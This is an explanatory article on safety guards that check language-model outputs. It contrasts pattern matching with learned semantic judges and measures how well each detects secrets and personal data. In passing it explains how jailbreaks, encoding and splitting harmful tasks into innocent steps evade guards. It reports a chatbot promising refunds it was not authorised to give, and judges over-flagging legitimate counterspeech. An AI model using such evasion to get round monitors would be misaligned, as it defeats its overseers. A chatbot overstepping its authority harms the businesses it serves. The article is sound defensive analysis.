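# Which harmful AI outputs can be caught by pattern matching and which need semantic judgment

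## What is the difference between matching a pattern and judging meaning?

An output guard checks the text a language model has produced before that text reaches a person or another program. Companies add guards to chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents because training alone does not reliably keep a model from producing harmful output, such as a customer's account number or working malware. Some guards use pattern checks, which search the output for particular sequences of characters. Others use a learned judge, a trained model that estimates what the text means and whether that meaning is harmful. The choice matters because only some harmful outputs have a recognisable written form. Credit card numbers do, but encouragement to stop taking a prescribed medicine has no fixed wording.

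### Where a guard sits and what it can do

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a page from the manual for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, lists five places for a check: the user's message, retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, the model's calls to outside tools, and the finished response. An output guard checks the finished response before the user sees it. Much the same checks apply to tool calls, which are also text that the model wrote.

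When the guard finds nothing wrong, it lets the output through. Otherwise, it can mask the offending part, or block the response and return a message the customer wrote in advance, according to *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a product guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. It can also discard the response and have the model generate another, or escalate the case to a person. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, adds a warning as a middle option for agents that run commands on real computers.

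Redacting part of a response, unlike blocking all of it, requires knowing where the offending text begins and ends. A pattern match gives that position, but a model that returns one score for the whole response does not, so a guard that relies on the score must allow or block the entire response.

### Checks that compare characters

The simplest check searches for an exact string. AWS's word filters do this with a list of profanities or competitors' names. If the list contains "internal use only", the check catches that phrase but misses "Internal-Use Only".

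Normalisation addresses that sort of miss by rewriting the output into one standard form, such as all lower case with no hyphens, before comparing it. Microsoft sells data loss prevention (DLP) software, which detects sensitive data leaving an organisation. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes a setting that ignores case and delimiters, so 078-05-1120 and 078051120 count as the same number. Without normalisation, somebody has to list every variant by hand. For keywords that mix Chinese or Japanese with English, Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* advises customers to enter each one twice, with and without a space between the scripts.

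A regular expression describes the format of the text to find, so nobody has to list every string. Microsoft's expression for Argentine national identity numbers matches two digits, a period, three digits, a period and three more digits. It also matches the number in "12.345.678 pesos", because Argentines write large sums in the same format.

Software can reduce such accidental matches by checking for more evidence. Some identifiers, such as payment card numbers, contain a checksum, a digit computed from the others. Nine in ten random strings of the right length fail the checksum test. Argentine identity numbers have no checksum, so Microsoft's software reports a match only if a term such as "DNI" or "Identidad" appears within 250 characters. In Microsoft's worked example, where the software looks for US social security numbers close to a name, a date of birth or an account number, it misses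 one real number because the search window ends partway through the person's name.

A number in the right format with a relevant keyword beside it could still be a made-up example from a training manual. Exact data matching settles this by comparing the output with real records. The organisation turns its table of customers into hashes (codes that nobody can feasibly reverse) and uploads only the hashes. The software then finds a candidate number in the text, hashes it and looks for the result in the table, which can hold up to 100 million rows. Microsoft's *Create and manage exact data match sensitive info types* gives the example of a bank flagging only its own customers' account numbers. The method still needs an ordinary pattern to find the candidate, so the software never looks up a number in a layout that the pattern does not cover.

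Fingerprinting extends the idea to longer material. In an example from Microsoft's *Document fingerprinting*, a company uploads a blank patent form, and the software stores a hash that represents its wording and uses it to recognise filled-in copies. An administrator can require 30% to 90% of the text to match, or all of it, in which case a small deviation lets a document go undetected. Similar tools exist for images. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety tools for open models, points out that the hash tools for child sexual abuse images find only images that somebody has already hashed. This is a serious gap, particularly for guards on generative models, because most of what an image model produces is new.

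### Checks that estimate meaning

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual way to train a guard classifier. People collect thousands of safe and unsafe texts, sorted according to a policy, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. It can then flag a threat that contains no word on any list. The classifier isn't given the written policy, so it has to infer the rule from the examples, and it must be retrained when the policy changes. But it is fast and cheap to run.

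A probe is a small model trained to find signs of harm in a language model's activations instead of reading the text. Activations are long lists of numbers that the language model computes as it processes each token (a word or a piece of one). The simplest probe described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each token's activations by learned weights, averages the results over the whole text and compares the average with a threshold. The deployed model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. The best probes in that study performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the computing cost. But probes can fail on text unlike their training data. Earlier designs trained on short texts did badly on long ones. The study's new designs dealt with that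 problem, but not fully with jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on users' requests for help with cyberattacks, not on model outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, applies the technique to outputs and scores the response at every token while the user is still receiving it, so a guard can cut off a response partway through. The method averages the scores because otherwise a single token with an unusually high activation could get a harmless response flagged.

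The most flexible check is a language model with a written policy in its prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a piece of content, and returns a verdict and its reasoning. OpenAI gives the example of a video game forum that writes its own rule against discussing cheats. The forum doesn't have to collect examples or retrain a model, and it can edit the rule if it works badly. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of the company's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute.

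Commercial products mix these methods, sometimes under a single label. The filter for personally identifiable information (PII) described in AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* combines regular expressions that the customer writes with a machine-learning detector that uses context. Someone who knows only that a system has a "PII filter" therefore can't predict much about which mistakes it will make.

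### Two ways of drawing the line

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the distinction. Of all the strings of text a model could produce, the provider permits a set P. A guard is a function f that leaves an output x unchanged if x is in P and otherwise replaces it with another string that is in P, such as "I am unable to answer".

Whether software can fully check an output depends on how the provider defines P. A syntactic constraint specifies patterns, for example by requiring that the output contain no slur from a given list. Software can check this completely because it only has to look for those patterns. A semantic constraint concerns what the text conveys, such as a rule that the output must not explain how to carry out an illegal act. No comparable procedure exists for semantic constraints in general, so a learned judge estimates whether the output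 meets them. Glukhov and colleagues argue that encoded text makes it impossible to tell from the output alone.

Providers nearly always want to restrict what an output means, even when their rules only specify its wording. A provider might ban a list of explosive compounds to avoid helping people build bombs, but the list would block a chemistry lesson and miss instructions that refer to "the white powder". Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) make this point in terms of computability theory in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. A guard can enforce a ban on certain phrasings exactly, blocking every forbidden output and passing every permitted one, but this does not establish that the forbidden outputs are the unsafe ones.

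A provider could close the gap by permitting only responses from a pre-approved list, an option Glukhov and colleagues consider. This would prevent unexpected outputs, but the language model would not be very useful.

Better patterns cannot help when harmful and harmless outputs contain exactly the same characters. Yang gives the example of a command that retrieves stored passwords from a computer cluster. An engineer might run it to fix a fault, or a thief might run it to steal, so a check that reads only characters must block both uses or neither. A judge may be able to tell them apart, but only if it also receives the surrounding context.

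### Counting the mistakes

Three numbers describe how well any of these checks performs. Suppose that 10,000 outputs pass through a guard, that 100 of them are truly harmful, and that the guard sorts them as follows (the counts are invented):

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful outputs that the check flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, here 80 out of 179, or about 45%.

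A check that wrongly flags only one harmless output in a hundred can still be wrong in more than half of its alarms, because harmless outputs are so much more common than harmful ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 outputs were harmful, the same check would catch 8 of them and raise about 100 false alarms. Its precision would fall to roughly 7%, even though its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same. A buyer therefore can't learn much from a precision figure without knowing the share of harmful outputs in the test.

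Recall alone is even easier to misread, since a guard that blocks everything has perfect recall. In practice, an operator trades false positives against misses. Microsoft's patterns have three confidence levels, and the high level produces the fewest false positives and the most misses. With a probe, the operator makes the same trade by adjusting its threshold.

### Repeatable verdicts and correct ones

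Pattern checks run quickly and take little compute, and people can audit them. An engineer who wants to know why the guard blocked a response can point to the rule and the characters that matched. The checks are also deterministic, so the same input always gets the same verdict, even if that verdict is wrong. A rule that mistakes a sum in pesos for an identity number will do so every time that sum appears, but the engineer can reproduce the mistake and usually see which other inputs will trigger it.

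A learned judge can handle wording that nobody listed, which is a large advantage, but its mistakes are harder to foresee, partly because its answers can vary at random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services give varying answers even at temperature zero, a setting at which the model always picks the most probable next token and so should give repeatable answers. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured this variation using Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. The model compared two models' answers to each of 50 prompts ten times, at temperature zero and with identical inputs. Its verdict never changed on 40 prompts, but on the other ten, about one in three pairs of runs disagreed. The task was to pick the better answer, not the harmful one, so the rate for safety verdicts could well differ.

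Even without the randomness, a judge can react to things that should make no difference, which is a worse problem. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested whether verdicts change when the policy is reworded but keeps the same meaning. It found that, even on clear-cut cases, rewording changed 2.7% of verdicts for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku, 3.7% for a DeepSeek model and 6.5% for a Gemini model. The Gemini figure rises to 21.5% if unreadable replies count as changed verdicts.

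In one case, an AI agent correctly refused a plainly illegal request, but the judge called its behaviour unsafe. The judge repeated this apparently wrong verdict in all three reruns. When the experimenters moved an exception clause that was irrelevant to the case to the front of the policy, the verdict changed to safe.

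## What decides whether a harm can be caught by its surface?

Because pattern checks are cheap and repeatable, an operator has good reason to use them wherever they work. They work when a harmful output contains characters that harmless outputs do not. Four questions show whether a particular harm is like that:

1. Is the forbidden item known in advance? An operator can store its own database password, but not a threat that nobody has written yet.
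2. Does it have a fixed form? Payment card numbers follow a few standard formats. Threats do not.
3. Can a surface twin exist? A surface twin is a harmless output that looks the same as the harmful one to any check that reads only its characters.
4. Does the harm survive rewording? A password with two characters changed opens nothing, but a paraphrase of a confidential memo can give away as much as the original.

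Whether a harmful output has a harmless twin depends on how much of the output a check reads. A rule that searches only for dates can't distinguish a customer's birth date from the date of a concert. A judge that reads the whole sentence usually can, because only the date has a twin, not the words around it. Sometimes, though, the whole output is identical, character for character, to a harmless one, and reading more of it doesn't help.

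Rewording here means paraphrase, not encoding. A password spelled backwards still works for anyone who knows to reverse it, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, treats disguised content the same as the original. Encoding can hide any kind of harmful text, so it doesn't help distinguish harms.

### Six classes of harm

If the operator knows the string, and it is distinctive and useless once altered, an exact match is enough. If nobody has a list of the strings but they share an unusual format, a regular expression can find them, ideally with a checksum. If harmless text often has the same format, the regular expression can only flag possible matches, and something else has to use the surrounding text to judge them.

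Known content that stays harmful when paraphrased needs a fingerprint to catch copies and a semantic judge to catch paraphrases. If the content is neither known nor in a fixed form, only a judge can catch it. If an identical output could be harmless in another context, the other three answers hardly matter, because telling the two apart requires a fact that the output doesn't contain.

The table lists the six resulting classes. An API key is a password a program uses to log in to an online service, and a system prompt is the instructions a company gives a model before the user's first message.

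| Class | Examples | Suitable check | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Known strings | A stored password, the code name of an unannounced product | Exact match after normalisation | Misses variants that normalisation doesn't undo; flags ordinary words that double as secrets |
| 2. Fixed formats | Card numbers, API keys with a standard prefix | Regular expression, with a checksum where one exists | Flags test numbers and placeholders; misses new formats |
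| 3. Formats whose meaning depends on context | Birth dates, PINs, medical record numbers | Pattern to find candidates, judge to confirm them | Flags harmless dates and numbers |
| 4. Known content that can return in other words | A system prompt, a confidential memo | Fingerprint for copies, judge for paraphrase | Misses loose paraphrase; flags shared boilerplate |
| 5. Harm that lies in the meaning | Dangerous instructions, encouragement of self-harm, harassment without slurs | Judge | Flags legitimate work on the same topic; misses indirect wording |
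| 6. Harm that depends on outside facts | A false statement, data sent to the wrong person, one part of a harmful whole | Lookup, access control or conversation history | Blocks the harmless twin or passes the harmful one |

The classes sort individual outputs rather than topics, so a single privacy policy might cover all six. A customer's account number is a known string if the company has a list of its customers. A stranger's card number has a distinctive format, and their birth date has a common one. A doctor's letter can leak in paraphrase, and a message can reveal somebody's illness without naming it. In an example from *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a postal address is appropriate for arranging a delivery but not in a product-support request. Whether regular expressions can protect privacy therefore depends on the output.

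### One output from each class

These are the answers for six sample outputs, one from each class in order:

| Output | Known in advance? | Fixed form? | Surface twin? | Harm survives rewording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's database password | Yes | Not needed | Almost never, if random | No |
| A stranger's API key | No | Yes | Rarely | No |
| "She was born on 14 March 1988" | No | Yes | Of the date, often | Yes |
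| A memo about a factory closure | Yes | No | Of a long copied passage, rarely | Yes |
| A message that bullies a classmate | No | No | Of the words, often | Yes |
| A chatbot's false promise of a refund | No | No | Of the whole output | Yes |

A random ten-character password is one of more than 10<sup>19</sup> possibilities, so it almost never appears by accident. If the administrator chose "Liverpool" instead, the password would still be a known string, but exact matching would no longer suit it, because the guard would also block harmless answers that name the city or its football club.

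Pattern matching can find many API keys without a list of them all, because many issuers start their keys with a fixed prefix. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Sensitive Data Protection release notes* listed dedicated detectors for Anthropic, Gemini and OpenAI keys. A key can't be paraphrased to avoid detection, since it doesn't work if its characters change. But a key from an unfamiliar issuer may get through until somebody writes a pattern for it. How often such patterns succeed in practice has to be measured.

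Birth dates are harder to catch by pattern because they look like other dates. Google Cloud's *InfoTypes and infoType detectors* describes one detector meant to find every date, including words like "today", and another that looks for context suggesting that a date is somebody's birthday. It lists the birthday detector among those that can make a scan much slower, so checking context can add time even without a language model. A pattern also has no birth date to match in "She turned 38 yesterday", but anyone who knows when the model wrote that can work out the date, so this kind of output needs a judge from the start.

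One piece of information may need two checks, as the factory memo shows. The company can fingerprint the memo to catch long copied passages. But Microsoft requires at least 256 characters of text to create a fingerprint, and "We are closing the Leeds plant in May" has 37. An exact match would catch that sentence, but not "Leeds has until spring". Only a judge that knows what the memo contains has much chance of connecting the two sentences.

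The line "Nobody saved you a seat because nobody wanted to" can be bullying, but it contains no word that a sensible list would ban, and a novelist could use it in a story about a lonely child. A judge can use the surrounding text to tell the difference. Filters built around toxic language miss much of what judges flag, even when the subject is toxicity. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared four filters, including word lists, with three guard models. In the representation and toxicity category, 2,948 sentences flagged by guard models got past all four filters. Some of those flags may have been wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how much real harm the filters missed.

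The refund promise resembles a real case described in *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026), in which an Air Canada chatbot committed the airline to refund terms it had not authorised. At an airline with a more generous policy, the same answer would have been correct. The guard can't tell from the wording what an airline's policy is, so it has to look the policy up.

### Why a surface twin defeats every rule that reads only the text

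Yang's password command looks the same whether an engineer or a thief runs it, which is an instance of a general result. Whether an output *x* is harmful depends on both *x* and everything relevant outside it, *c*, such as who will read it, so harm is a function *H*(*x*, *c*). *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) uses a similar formula, in which harm depends on the text, the intent and the context. A check that uses only the text computes a different function, *f*(*x*).

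If an output *x* is harmful in circumstances *c*₁ and harmless in circumstances *c*₂, the check must be wrong in one of them, because *f*(*x*) is the same in both and the check either blocks both or passes both. More rules can't fix this, because any combination of rules that read only *x* is still a function of *x*. Zhang and Jiang give the example of an AI agent forwarding an email to an outside address, which is ordinary business if the company trusts the recipient and a leak if it doesn't.

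Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, prove a version of the argument for AI agents. They imagine the same document reaching an agent twice, once from a person with permission for a certain action and once from an attacker without it. A deterministic defence that has only the user's request and the information available to the model cannot determine who wrote the document, so it must decide the same way both times, either letting the attacker through or turning the authorised person away.

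The argument doesn't depend on how the check works, so it also applies to learned judges. It still holds if the judge's verdict varies. Suppose a judge blocks *x* with probability *p*. It misses the harmful case with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly blocks the harmless one with probability *p*. The two error rates always add up to 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin, and the operator can lower one only by raising the other.

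When a fragment of a harmful output also appears in harmless text, a pattern that reads only the fragment can't tell the two apart, but a judge that reads the surrounding text might. Yang found that writing more rules didn't help with threats of this kind.

A judge can have all the text it needs and still get the answer wrong. Schwarz tested this on 70 pairs of requests, each pairing a harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. The judges were probes on five open models, trained on ordinary collections of harmful and harmless requests, which they could separate almost perfectly. On the matched pairs, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones, apparently because they had learned to recognise dangerous subjects more than dangerous requests.

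This problem can be fixed, unlike that of exact twins, because the two requests in a pair contain different words. Training on matched pairs recovered the distinction for all three models Schwarz tried it on. The experiment used requests, so the rates for outputs could differ.

In theory, two outputs can differ without any practical filter being able to tell which is harmful. Cryptographers have designed puzzles that are quick to set but take a long, predictable amount of computing to solve. Assuming such puzzles exist, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that any language model could have a malicious counterpart whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's outputs, even if the filter does more computing than the model. But they construct the standard of harm to suit the proof. The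 result rules out a filter that works for every conceivable model, and gives little indication of whether ordinary chatbots produce outputs like these.

### How extra information moves a harm to an easier class

One remedy for the problem in the twin argument is to give the check more than the text, most simply the rest of the conversation. OpenAI lets its models calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who only asks for it, but not for someone who also mentions wanting to buy enough explosives to build one. The arithmetic is identical, so a check that sees only the answer can't tell the two cases apart. With the conversation included, the decision depends on meaning, which a judge can at least try to assess.

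Sometimes the extra information removes the need for a judge. To find the personal data of known customers or patients, Microsoft recommends exact data matching against an extract from the company's own software. For anyone not on such a list, it recommends searching for standard formats. A hospital can therefore search for its own patients' exact identity numbers, while everyone else can only search for the format. Microsoft also recommends labelling project data by where it is stored, so a file from the restricted folder gets the restricted label without anyone having to interpret its contents.

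Judging whether the recipient should have the information is more complicated. Researchers often define privacy as contextual integrity, which means that a disclosure is proper if it fits its setting. Deciding whether it fits requires knowing the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) reduces the decision to two requirements. The situation must call for the information, and the recipient must have a legitimate role in that situation. For instance, a doctor might be entitled to a patient's records at the clinic, but not when they meet at a parents' evening.

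If somebody has recorded these facts, ordinary software can apply the rule. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a document retrieval system that does this without using a language model in the policy decision. *Say Something Else* (2026) is less optimistic about fixed rules, because a detail that suits a close friend may be risky to tell a manager, and people often disagree about what violates privacy. Both seem right about different settings, since a hospital can record which staff treat which patients, but people don't record what they would tell each friend.

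Access control can also replace judgment about an agent's actions. In the system that Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose, an agent may act only if everyone whose information influenced the action has permission for it. Suppose Ava asks the agent to update a customer's record using a report by Ben. The software allows the update only if both of them may edit the record, so it doesn't have to check whether Ben's report contains a trick.

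This guarantee requires an accurate record of who wrote everything the model read, and the rule may block legitimate work. Permissions also can't show which of two permitted actions the user wanted, so determining that still takes a model or clearer instructions.

Whether an output is harmful can also depend on earlier messages. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a person can ask for the parts of a ransomware program in separate conversations, and each part may be ordinary code. A guard with no record of the other conversations would then have no reason to flag any part.

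Showing a guard model more of the history helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. *AgentHazard* (2026) splits harmful tasks for computer-using agents into steps that look innocent. When guard models received only the first step, none flagged more than 5% of the tasks. When they received every step, the best of them, Llama Guard 3, flagged only 27%. The guards were judging instructions to agents, but a guard on outputs faces the same difficulty.

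A guard can be given a relevant fact and still fail to use it. Zhang and Jiang discuss an agent that pays a plausible sum to a plausible payee who is actually a thief. To catch this, the guard has to compare the payment the user asked for with the one the agent is making. In their experiments, adding the user's goal to the guard's input wasn't enough without a structured comparison of goal and action. An operator who can state the comparison exactly, such as "the payee must be named in the user's request", can use a simple rule instead.

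### Some borderline cases

Exact matching can find a slur, since the operator can list the word in advance, but it can't distinguish a history lesson that quotes the slur from an insult that uses it. OpenAI would let a model quote propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" if the answer identifies it as propaganda and explains the harm, but not if it repeats the line without criticism. A judge therefore has to decide how a matched passage uses the word. In practice, this puts many slurs in class 3, along with birth dates.

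Quotation marks don't reliably show whether a text is quoting a harmful statement or making one. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied hateful or false statements paired with replies that objected to them. The replies often repeated the original's words, sharing an average of 3.4 consecutive words with it, and people writing informally often leave out the quotation marks.

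GPT-4, one of the best models at the time, wrongly classified 9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful. Across hate speech and misinformation together, its false-positive rate was 16% on replies where it had mistaken a quotation for the writer's own view, and 5% on the others. Prompts that explained the difference between quoting a view and holding it reduced the errors. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a current judge would make this mistake, but they show that replies quoting harmful text are a good place to test for it.

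An operator can avoid the problem by banning the word in every context, as the maker of a reading app for small children might, but this also blocks the history lesson. Such a policy may harm adults more. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* cites earlier work in which blocklists suppressed non-pornographic writing by queer people and sex educators.

A public telephone number poses the opposite problem, because it is easy to detect by its format but often harmless. In an example from Google Cloud, the software rates (415) 555-0890 as "very likely" to be a phone number. That rating is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whose number it is or whether anyone minds it being shared. OpenAI tells its models to give out the office number of a city's mayor but withhold the mayor's personal number. A guard can apply most of that rule by checking numbers against a directory of official ones.

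But the whole web would be the wrong directory to search, because OpenAI's rule protects private information even if somebody has already posted it online. OpenAI also lets a user upload an alumni directory and get back a table of names and phone numbers. The guard would need access to the upload to check that the model had only rearranged what the user already had.

Programmers put placeholder keys in documentation to show readers where their own keys should go. A regular expression will flag a placeholder that has the right prefix and length. A checksum may not help, because people often design test values to pass one. Google Cloud lets customers write exclusion rules, for instance to ignore a company's internal test email addresses, and the same method works for a list of known placeholders. This adds an exact match to the format check, and both take little compute.

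The exclusion should cover only the exact placeholder strings, not every key that appears near the word "example". Programmers sometimes paste a working key into sample code, and the broader exclusion would let it through. If a key is on neither list, only the company that issued it can confirm whether it still works.

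## How well do pattern checks find secrets and personal data?

Pattern checks should do best on card numbers, access keys and other items with a fixed form. How well they do depends largely on how distinctive that form is. A string in the format of a modern GitHub access key is almost certainly one, but a nine-digit number could be a tax number, a bank code or a parcel tracking number.

Exact data matching is the most reliable way to detect values on an organisation's own list. For other values, a detector has to combine weaker evidence from the string's format, its checksum if it has one, how random it looks and the words around it.

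### What a checksum adds

Payment card numbers end in a check digit, which the issuer calculates with the Luhn formula. To test a number, software starts from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The total for a valid number is a multiple of ten.

Programmers often use 4111 1111 1111 1111 as a test card number. Doubling every second digit turns it into 8121 2121 2121 2121. Those digits add up to 30, so the number passes. If someone mistypes the last digit as a 2, the total is 31 and the number fails.

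The formula catches every mistake in a single digit, as it was designed to. Passing it is only weak evidence that a number belongs to a card, because one in ten random strings of digits passes. A list of 1,000 random 16-digit order numbers would contain about 100 that pass.

For this reason, the rule in Microsoft's *Credit card number* reports a card with high confidence only if the number passes the Luhn check and supporting evidence, such as a relevant keyword, appears within 300 characters. The rule also ignores reserved numbers, such as those banks use for testing. Microsoft's *Customize a built-in sensitive information type* explains that real card numbers usually appear near certain keywords or an expiry date. Customers can remove the requirement for supporting evidence, but Microsoft advises lowering the rule's confidence score if they do.

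### Why an email address is easier than a nine-digit number

A pattern check can identify an email address with little supporting evidence, because few other strings consist of a name, an @ sign and a domain in that order. Nine digits in a row are more ambiguous, because they could be a US social security number, a Canadian social insurance number, a US bank routing number or something else.

Canadian social insurance numbers have a checksum, according to Microsoft's *Canada social insurance number*, so software can reject most random strings. US social security numbers have no checksum. The routing number rule in Microsoft's *What the sensitive information types in SharePoint Server 2016 look for* doesn't use one either, and it accepts any nine consecutive digits that begin with 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 or 8, so seven in ten random nine-digit strings would match.

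Microsoft's *U.S. social security number (SSN)* describes a rule that requires a keyword within 300 characters of the number at every confidence level. Numbers that follow the structure used before 2011 get high confidence if they have dashes or spaces, and medium confidence if they don't. In 2011 the US government began assigning the numbers at random, which left software with less structure to check. Numbers that fit only the newer scheme get low confidence.

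Microsoft also suggests acting on a high-confidence pattern after five to ten matches and on a low-confidence one after 20 or more. This makes sense for documents, since a file with 20 possible Social Security numbers could well be a payroll record. A chatbot's answer is more likely to leak one person's number, so an output guard can seldom rely on match counts.

In practice, pattern matches for email addresses are genuine far more often than matches for phone numbers. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, used regular expressions and extra rules to search the Pile, a collection of 383 billion tokens of text for training language models. After checking samples of the matches by hand, they estimated that 12.6 million of the 16.4 million email matches were genuine, or 77%. For ordinary US phone numbers, the estimate was about 278,000 out of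 1.28 million, or 22%.

The detector behind those phone figures already rejected numbers with invalid area codes, placeholders such as 123-456-7890, and matches near an ISBN or a part number. An older detector without these rules had a precision close to zero. The new one could still mistake "MAXINT=2147483647" for a phone number, because 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store, begins with 214, an area code for Dallas. Subramani and colleagues checked only what the detectors had flagged, so their figures don't measure how many real numbers the detectors missed.

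### Measuring how random a string looks

Many secrets have no standard format. Software can still look for strings that seem too random to be words, using a measure called entropy. The usual formula is H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each distinct character's share of the string. A string of eight identical letters scores 0, and a string of eight different characters scores 3 bits per character.

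Biringa and Kul (2025), in *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs*, sort the credentials that programmers leave in code into eight types. One type is generic secrets, which are random strings with high entropy and no standard format. Another is passwords, which include short secrets with an entropy below 3.5. One of their example passwords, "SsdGacriqvn", has 11 different characters and scores 3.46 on the formula above, the highest score an 11-character string can get. A scanner that required 3.5 bits would therefore miss every password of that length, even a random one.

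For short secrets, nearby words are a better clue. Biringa and Kul give another example, a seven-character secret that a programmer had stored in a variable named "token_secret". Only the variable's name marks it as sensitive. In a chatbot's answer, the words "the password is" can serve the same purpose, but a keyword rule also has to avoid flagging sentences such as "the password is case-sensitive".

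High entropy also causes false alarms, because software produces many random-looking strings that aren't secret, such as the hashes that label files and saved versions of code. A scanner can't tell these hashes from secrets by measuring randomness, since both are about as random as they can be.

### Keys that issuers design to be found

A company that issues keys can avoid this problem by choosing a better format, as the code-hosting service GitHub did in 2021. Its old access tokens were strings of 40 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f), which GitHub describes as indistinguishable from hashes. Every token in the new format starts with a prefix for its type, such as "ghp_" for a personal access token (GitHub, *Authentication token format updates are generally available*, 2021).

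The prefix includes an underscore so that it can't appear by accident in a random string of standard Base64, an encoding that programs often use to write binary data as text. The standard Base64 alphabet has no underscore. GitHub expected the prefix alone to bring its scanner's false-positive rate down to 0.5%, presumably meaning the share of matches that are false alarms.

The last six characters of each token are a checksum calculated with CRC32, a standard method. The checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so random characters after the right prefix would almost never pass, and a match is far stronger evidence than a match on the single Luhn digit. A scanner can run the test without querying GitHub's database.

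The prefix and checksum don't make the tokens easier to guess. A token is still 40 characters long, with a four-character prefix, 30 random characters and a six-character checksum. All 40 characters in an old token were random, but each had only 16 possible values, giving 160 bits of entropy. Each of the 30 random characters in a new token has 62 possible values, giving 178 bits.

GitHub later gave the same design to the tokens for npm, its library of JavaScript packages. The web-hosting company Vercel has also added prefixes to its keys, and it now automatically revokes any that appear in public code on GitHub. An output guard can detect these formats about as reliably as pattern matching can detect anything. But a new format doesn't make existing keys easier to detect, which is partly why GitHub urged its users to replace their old tokens.

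### Tests on personal data

Names are the main obstacle for regular expressions, because they have no fixed format and nobody can list them all. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this by comparing regular expressions with Presidio, an open-source tool first developed by Microsoft. Presidio combines regular expressions with a small trained model that finds names. The test used 100 invented CVs containing 900 personal details. The study aimed to remove personal data from text before sending it to a language model, but the same methods can check what a model writes.

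The regular expressions caught 88.9% of the 900 details and took a median of 0.20 milliseconds per CV. They found every email address, phone number, street address, postcode and date of birth. The 100 details they missed were all names of the applicants' references. Presidio caught all 900 details but took a median of 37.59 milliseconds per CV.

The software already had the name of each CV's owner and searched for it as a known string. Without those names, the regular expressions would presumably have missed the applicants' first names and surnames as well, and caught only 600 of the 900 details, or 67%. An output guard for a customer service bot could often use the same method, since the company usually knows which customer is logged in.

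The CVs were also a very easy test. They all had the same layout and averaged 523 characters. The program that generated them chose from ten first names, ten surnames and five references. The birth-date pattern matched only dates that followed "DOB" or "Date of birth", and the CVs included such a label. The team also had to tune Presidio by giving it a list of terms to ignore, because the name-finding model tagged the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. Yashwant and colleagues expect all the methods to miss some details in messier text.

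The difference in speed has little effect on the total wait, because a typical call to the language model took 9.12 seconds and Presidio added only 0.41% to that. A faster combination, which used the trained model for names and regular expressions for everything else, also caught all 900 details and took 13.48 milliseconds.

Presidio did far worse in a harder test. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages, containing 51 types of personal information, including religion, allergies and trade union membership. Presidio found 23% of the details that appeared in full, 7% of obfuscated ones and 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a social security number. The language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 78% and 84% of the partial mentions.

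The 7% figure is less worrying than it looks, because the obfuscated category includes placeholders such as "[NAME]", which reveal nothing if a guard misses them. It also includes names and numbers garbled by scanning errors, which a reader might still work out. The failure on partial mentions is more serious, because a fragment can make the rest easier to recover.

Presidio also did badly on the most sensitive details, finding 7% of them, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude. This is expected, since details such as a person's religion have no format for a regular expression to match. But the language models' lead may be exaggerated, because a language model wrote the records, and Vats and colleagues warn that it may have stated such facts more clearly than people would.

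Presidio raised many false alarms on text full of numbers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,000 online mathematics lessons. Presidio found 75% of the personal details, but only 25% of its alarms were correct. A fraction such as 4/12 looks like a date, and a subtraction such as "500 - 70 - 2000" can look like a social security number. Presidio raised 3,386 false alarms for dates and 344 for driving licence numbers, in lessons that contained only three real dates and two real licence numbers.

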